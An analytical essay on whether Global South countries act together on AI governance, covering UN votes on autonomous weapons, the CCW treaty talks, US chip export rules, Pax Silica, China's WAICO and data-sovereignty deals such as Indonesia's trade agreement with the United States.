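The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and these votes are the best-documented case of how developing countries vote on an AI rule. Support has been very high throughout. The first resolution got 152 votes in December 2023, and a forum post, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, reports 166 a year later. Only 3 states voted against in 2024 and 15 abstained, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The UN voting record for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows 164 in favour, 6 against and 7 abstaining. In 2026, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counted 163 supporters.

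Small changes in these totals mean little. In 2024 the number of yes votes rose from 161 in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, to 166 in the full Assembly a month later. According to the forum post, the whole increase came from five states that voted yes only the second time: Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada.

The United Nations First Committee adopted the resolution on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The roll call shows that BRICS members split three ways.

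| Vote | BRICS members | Selected other countries |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | Brazil, Egypt, Ethiopia, India, Indonesia, South Africa, UAE | Kenya, Kuwait, Nigeria, Pakistan, Qatar |
| Abstained | China, Iran | Argentina, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |
| Against | Russia | Israel, North Korea, United States |

Most of the South voted together. Comparing the roll call with the G77's membership gives roughly 105 votes in favour, 6 abstentions (counting China's) and one vote against, North Korea's. The group's turnout was far higher than for the scientific panel three months later. However, about 51 of the 57 other states that voted were also in favour, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. Developing countries supported the resolution at about the same rate as everyone else, so the vote shows that they agree, but not that they share a distinctively Southern position.

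The coalitions on weapons also differ from those on frontier AI. Nigeria, which refused to give in to "paranoia" about AI in general, wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. Türkiye wants a UN convention on AI but abstained on the weapons resolution.

The texts were also fairly easy to support. The 2024 resolution set up a new forum for talks under the UN. The 2025 resolution dropped any mandate for further such talks and mostly urged members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to finish their own work "with a view to future negotiation". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called the 2025 resolution "a modest approach" and regretted that it did not launch treaty negotiations.

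India's position has probably changed less than its votes on the two resolutions suggest. It was one of only four countries to vote against the 2023 resolution, and in 2025 it voted in favour. India may have changed its vote because the 2025 text sent states back to the CCW, which it has long argued is the right place for these talks. The CCW decides by consensus, so India can block a result that it dislikes. India also abstained in separate votes on three paragraphs. On one of them, China, Japan, Saudi Arabia and South Korea also abstained, while Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa voted in favour.

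Support dropped when the subject was nuclear weapons. In the same autumn session, Mexico and others proposed a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). It calls on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in ultimate control of the use of these weapons. Mexico has no nuclear weapons to restrict, while India, Pakistan, China and North Korea would be accepting a limit on their own forces. The totals don't show how many of the 44 abstentions came from the South. A broader resolution on military AI passed by 166 votes to 5, with Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against.

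### The failed push for a treaty

General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly worked through the CCW. It has 128 parties, and most of the UN members outside it are developing countries, so the South has less weight there than in the Assembly. The CCW also decides by consensus, which reduces that weight further. Human Rights Watch (2024), a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, accused a handful of major military powers of repeatedly using the consensus rule to block negotiations.

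In September 2026, after years of talks, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). The next month, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that an expert group negotiate a new protocol over 25 days in 2027 (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Three of the seven are Latin American, and the other four are rich countries from other regions. Only Brazil and Panama belong to the G77.

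The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Around 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting through the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, but the news report describes the same outcome. The majority first proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, it then accepted a "protocol", and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". The text still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at about two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

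After three years of talks under a November 2023 mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. They left open whether it will be legally binding. Both mandates require consensus, so any state can still block an agreement.

Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and a large army, supported action and told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on its decision. The 2025 vote is the clearest guide to the Gulf states' positions. Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and the UAE voted in favour, and only Saudi Arabia abstained.

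The main division therefore ran between a few military powers and nearly everyone else. It did not set the South against the powerful, because Britain and France, both nuclear powers, voted with the majority in 2025, and Austria and Ireland have worked for a treaty as hard as any developing country. Within the South, China, Iran and Saudi Arabia did not vote yes, and India voted yes with reservations. Brazil's closest partners on this issue were Austria, Ireland and Mexico, while its BRICS partner Russia did the most to stop a treaty.

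## Do they bargain together over chips, data and partners?

Most developing countries could vote for the autonomous weapons resolution without giving up anything they hoped to buy. Chips are different because a few companies and governments control the supply and can offer each buyer separate terms.

### Who has the computing power

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their worldwide dataset, and China 15%. The dataset covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between the two countries is too wide for that to matter much.

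By early 2026 India's government had gathered about 38,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, for researchers and start-ups to rent at subsidised prices. In 2025 the American company xAI had about 200,000 at one site in Memphis. The Gulf is catching up fastest. Abu Dhabi is building a campus planned for five gigawatts, and a preliminary agreement in 2025 would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In Africa, the technology company Cassava planned to install 3,000 GPUs in South Africa and eventually 12,000 across five countries, about a fortieth of what the UAE could import in one year.

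### How Washington sorts its customers

The United States can decide who gets these chips because American companies design nearly all the best ones, and US export controls (government limits on supplying technology abroad) apply even after a chip leaves the country. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the aim was to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted security conditions.

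- **Top tier:** the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, could buy without a national limit.
- **Middle tier:** most other countries, including India, Brazil, South Africa and the Gulf monarchies, faced a cap.
- **Bottom tier:** countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran, could expect refusal.

The cap for a middle-tier country up to 2027 was 790 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as about 15,800 units (989 × 16). Governments that signed a security agreement with Washington could double their cap, and approved companies could import more.

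No developing country was in the top tier, but neither were Poland, Portugal, Switzerland or Israel. The cap also affected developing countries unequally. At around $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost $1.5 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. The UAE and India could expect to reach that limit, while Zambia could not have come near it. For most African governments the main obstacle was money, so they had little reason to devote diplomatic effort to a rule that mainly constrained richer members of the G77.

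The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and American partners and allies protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That same week Trump toured the Gulf and began replacing general limits with individual deals. Under the framework with the UAE, Emirati investors would finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE, and the UAE government would align its security rules with American ones. Most of the chips would go to American companies operating in the UAE. Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025 and raised its promised investment there to almost $1 trillion. The US Commerce Department then allowed the leading state-backed AI company in each country, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to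 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

Washington later relaxed its curbs on the UAE again after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline published alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Few developing countries can offer that kind of money or military help.

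### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies got around the controls by renting American chips in other countries, including Malaysia and Thailand, as The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported. A new US rule meant to stop this took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading customers over several connected sites. Centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

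The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers might divert them to China. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) says this could give American cloud firms an advantage in Thailand and raise costs for data centres there. The US Commerce Department presents the rule as closing a loophole, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the United States remains committed to spreading American technology for legitimate business. The rule could both block Chinese customers and leave Thai companies more dependent on American ones.

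The five countries share an obvious grievance, and the US government is taking public comments until 19 January 2027. No joint response had emerged by early December, although two weeks is a short time to organise one. Earlier, too, countries tended to accommodate Washington separately. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for the export of American AI chips from its territory, partly to reassure Washington, but it still ended up on the list. BRICS leaders have asked for easier access to "critical components", but neither BRICS nor the G77 has set common terms for buying them.

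### Pax Silica

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is the clearest invitation to leave a common front, and India joined it two months later. Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs it, told the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that the United States must ensure "American-led systems are the global default". Helberg rejected "weaponised dependency" when India signed, according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*. Southern ministers often make the same complaint about dependency on American companies.

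Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, as participants after the June 2026 summit. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reports that a wider group of 35, again including India, signed a statement at the summit endorsing "pro-growth and pro-innovation" regulation. On 15 November ten countries went further in the San Francisco Declaration, and four of them belong to the G77: India, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the ten agreed to strengthen enforcement of their national policies protecting sensitive technology and proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security.

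Membership in the coalition may bring goodwill and investment, but it does not guarantee access to chips. Bean, who supports the coalition, finds few tangible results so far and notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on a Sunday, and on the Monday the US government filed the rule that puts Singapore on the new licence list.

### China's offer

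China bases its claim to lead on a promise of access without political conditions. In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, which supports national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI, and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The initiative led to the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, 10 African states and 12 Asian ones, signed its founding agreement, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

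Eight more soon followed, which Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 members at that point. Comparing this list with the G77's shows 29 developing countries in both, besides China, or a little over a fifth of the G77. South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia and Pakistan joined, but India, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and every Gulf monarchy except Oman did not.

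SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, repeats a Chinese estimate that members cover nearly half the world's population. The true figure is closer to 40%, and more than two-fifths of those people live in China.

The organisation's priorities, which are close to the G77's own requests, are training and joint research, matching countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and supporting the UN. Ethiopia's government said that joining reflected its commitment to "international technology cooperation", according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). SESEC point out that it is still unclear whether the body will be a forum of equals or a channel for Chinese standards. It has barely started, as China became the first member to approve the agreement only in November, when membership stood at 38 (EconoTimes' *China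 Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026)).

Open-weight models are a more immediate attraction. Their developers publish the trained model for anyone to download, so a ministry or university can run it on its own machines, adapt it to a local language and keep using it if relations with the supplier go bad. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Users avoid the cost of training a model but still need chips to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips.

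Beijing may also start to restrict access to its technology. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a report on AsiaOne, explains that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through a website or app. Technology that is already public is exempt, and new open-source releases would get simpler licensing. Most customers would notice little, but a government that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model in its own data centre would need Beijing's permission. The 2023 initiative seemed to promise an escape from that sort of dependence.

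### India's offer

India presents itself as a bridge between the South and the West. Besides hosting the AI summit, it offers digital public infrastructure, which consists of shared systems that governments and companies can build services on. Examples include Aadhaar, its national digital identity, and UPI, its instant payment network. India has signed cooperation agreements on these systems with more than 20 countries. The Philippines, Ethiopia and Morocco have used MOSIP, an open-source identity platform developed in Bengaluru. These systems are cheap and India has tested them on more than a billion people, so they meet a need that neither an American cloud contract nor a Chinese model directly addresses.

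India cannot offer chips, since it imports its own. That helps explain its closeness to the United States. In February 2026 the two governments said they would greatly increase trade in GPUs and work towards common digital trade rules. This is ordinary prudence for India, but it makes it hard for India to organise other buyers against American terms.

### The Gulf as a supplier

The Gulf states have become suppliers as well as customers. The UAE announced a $1 billion fund for AI in Africa at the Johannesburg G20 summit in November 2025, and G42 and Microsoft had earlier announced a $1 billion data centre project in Kenya. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes the most detailed case, a plan for the American company Cerebras, G42 and an Emirati university to build an eight-exaflop supercomputer in India. It will be funded with Emirati capital and subject to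 Indian law, including India's data storage requirements.

Joshi sees this as a workable middle course between full independence and reliance on one great power. India gets the machine and keeps legal control of the data. But this kind of South-South cooperation gives countries more new options for financing than for chips. The chips are American, and the November rule applies to re-exports and later changes of use, so neither India nor the UAE fully controls what happens to the hardware.

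### Does a choice of suppliers help?

One argument is that competition among suppliers gives developing countries bargaining power, because a buyer with several options can threaten to leave instead of having to accept one supplier's price or go without. Dhanani (2026) argues in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that growing Chinese, Indian and Gulf offers are giving developing countries new choices and making American leadership harder. The threat works even if no buyer carries it out. Washington dropped the diffusion rule partly because capped countries might have bought from China instead, and open-weight models limit what any company can charge for a similar service.

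But each country uses this leverage alone. If Kenya gets a cheaper data centre because China and the UAE both want to build it, Zambia gains nothing, and Kenya has less need of a joint deal. Suppliers also have little reason to compete for a country that lacks cheap power, minerals and a big market. And since China, India and the UAE are all sellers now, buyers who joined together would have to bargain against some of the Global South's most powerful members.

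So far the largest coalitions have attracted different countries. None of the ten signatories in San Francisco is on SESEC's list of WAICO members.

| Country | Signed the San Francisco Declaration | In WAICO | Newly needs US chip licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | No | Yes | No |
| Malaysia | No | Yes | Yes |
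| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes | No |
| Thailand | No | No | Yes |
| UAE | Yes | No | No, already needed them |

Neither coalition formally bars its members from joining the other, and the licence list doesn't follow coalition membership. Countries can still deal with both sides, and many do. The November rule makes this harder for shared data centres. A Malaysian operator with American chips and large Chinese customers now has to get a licence or give up either the chips or the customers.

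### Data sovereignty after Osaka

Some large developing countries once jointly refused a deal on data. At the G20 summit in Osaka in June 2019, Japan's prime minister, Shinzo Abe, launched a declaration to promote international rules on the digital economy, including "data free flow with trust". India, Indonesia and South Africa would not sign. India argued that data was a new form of wealth and that countries should negotiate about it in the World Trade Organization (WTO), where every member has a say.

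Brazil, Argentina, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye signed, so the South did not refuse as a bloc. Signing did not show that a country believed in free data flows, since China and Russia also signed and had some of the world's strictest laws on keeping data at home. The three countries that refused were mainly protecting their freedom to make rules later.

The WTO talks that followed divided developing countries again. China, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Kenya joined a group negotiating an agreement on electronic commerce, while India and South Africa stayed out and objected to adding agreements among only some members to the WTO's rules. The United States had wanted the agreement to guarantee free data flows but withdrew its support for this in 2023 to keep more room to regulate its own technology companies. The text that most participants accepted in 2024 left the issue out, so developing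 countries did not have to take a position on it there.

Regional agreements show that many of these countries accept data flows with partners they choose. African leaders adopted a digital trade protocol for the African Continental Free Trade Area in 2024. It requires members to allow data transfers for business, with exceptions for public policy and security, but needs 22 ratifications to take effect. South Africa belongs to the trade area despite its refusal in Osaka. ASEAN governments, including Indonesia, announced in October 2025 that they had largely concluded a digital economy agreement that also covers data flows. India has relaxed its position at home. Its 2023 data protection law allows personal data to leave the country unless the government restricts the destination, although payment data must still be stored in India.

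These choices are consistent with data sovereignty if it means a state's right to decide, not a duty to keep all its data at home. Recent American trade deals are harder to reconcile with it. Argentina agreed to recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately. In October 2025, Malaysia promised to allow data transfers for business. It also promised to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement would jeopardise essential American interests. This gives the United States a say in Malaysia's later deals with its neighbours.

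### Indonesia's change of position

Indonesia moved furthest from its 2019 position. In July 2025 it accepted a framework that set the American tariff at 19% instead of the threatened 32%. In return, it agreed to recognise American data protection as adequate under Indonesian law, so that companies could be certain they were allowed to transfer personal data to the United States. That law, passed in 2022, normally allows transfers only if the receiving country protects data at least as well as Indonesia does, another safeguard is in place, or the person consents. Critics doubted that an honest assessment would have found American protection adequate, because the United States has no general federal privacy law.

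Indonesia also promised to support a permanent ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as software downloads. Indonesia, India and South Africa had previously resisted such a ban at the WTO because they wanted to keep the option of taxing digital imports. Indonesia left that common position in return for a separate offer.

Indonesian ministers replied that transfers would still be subject to national law and that the deal did not hand over the state's own records. They could also fairly say that Indonesia was already moving towards freer data flows, because the government had relaxed its storage rules for private companies a few months after Osaka. But Indonesia gave up the freedom to decide case by case whether the United States qualified, which its refusal in Osaka had protected.

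The two presidents signed the full agreement on 19 February 2026, but it still needed ratification. The next day the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that Indonesia had made concessions to reduce. Indonesia joined WAICO in July, and in November the United States added Indonesia to the list of countries that need licences for advanced chips.
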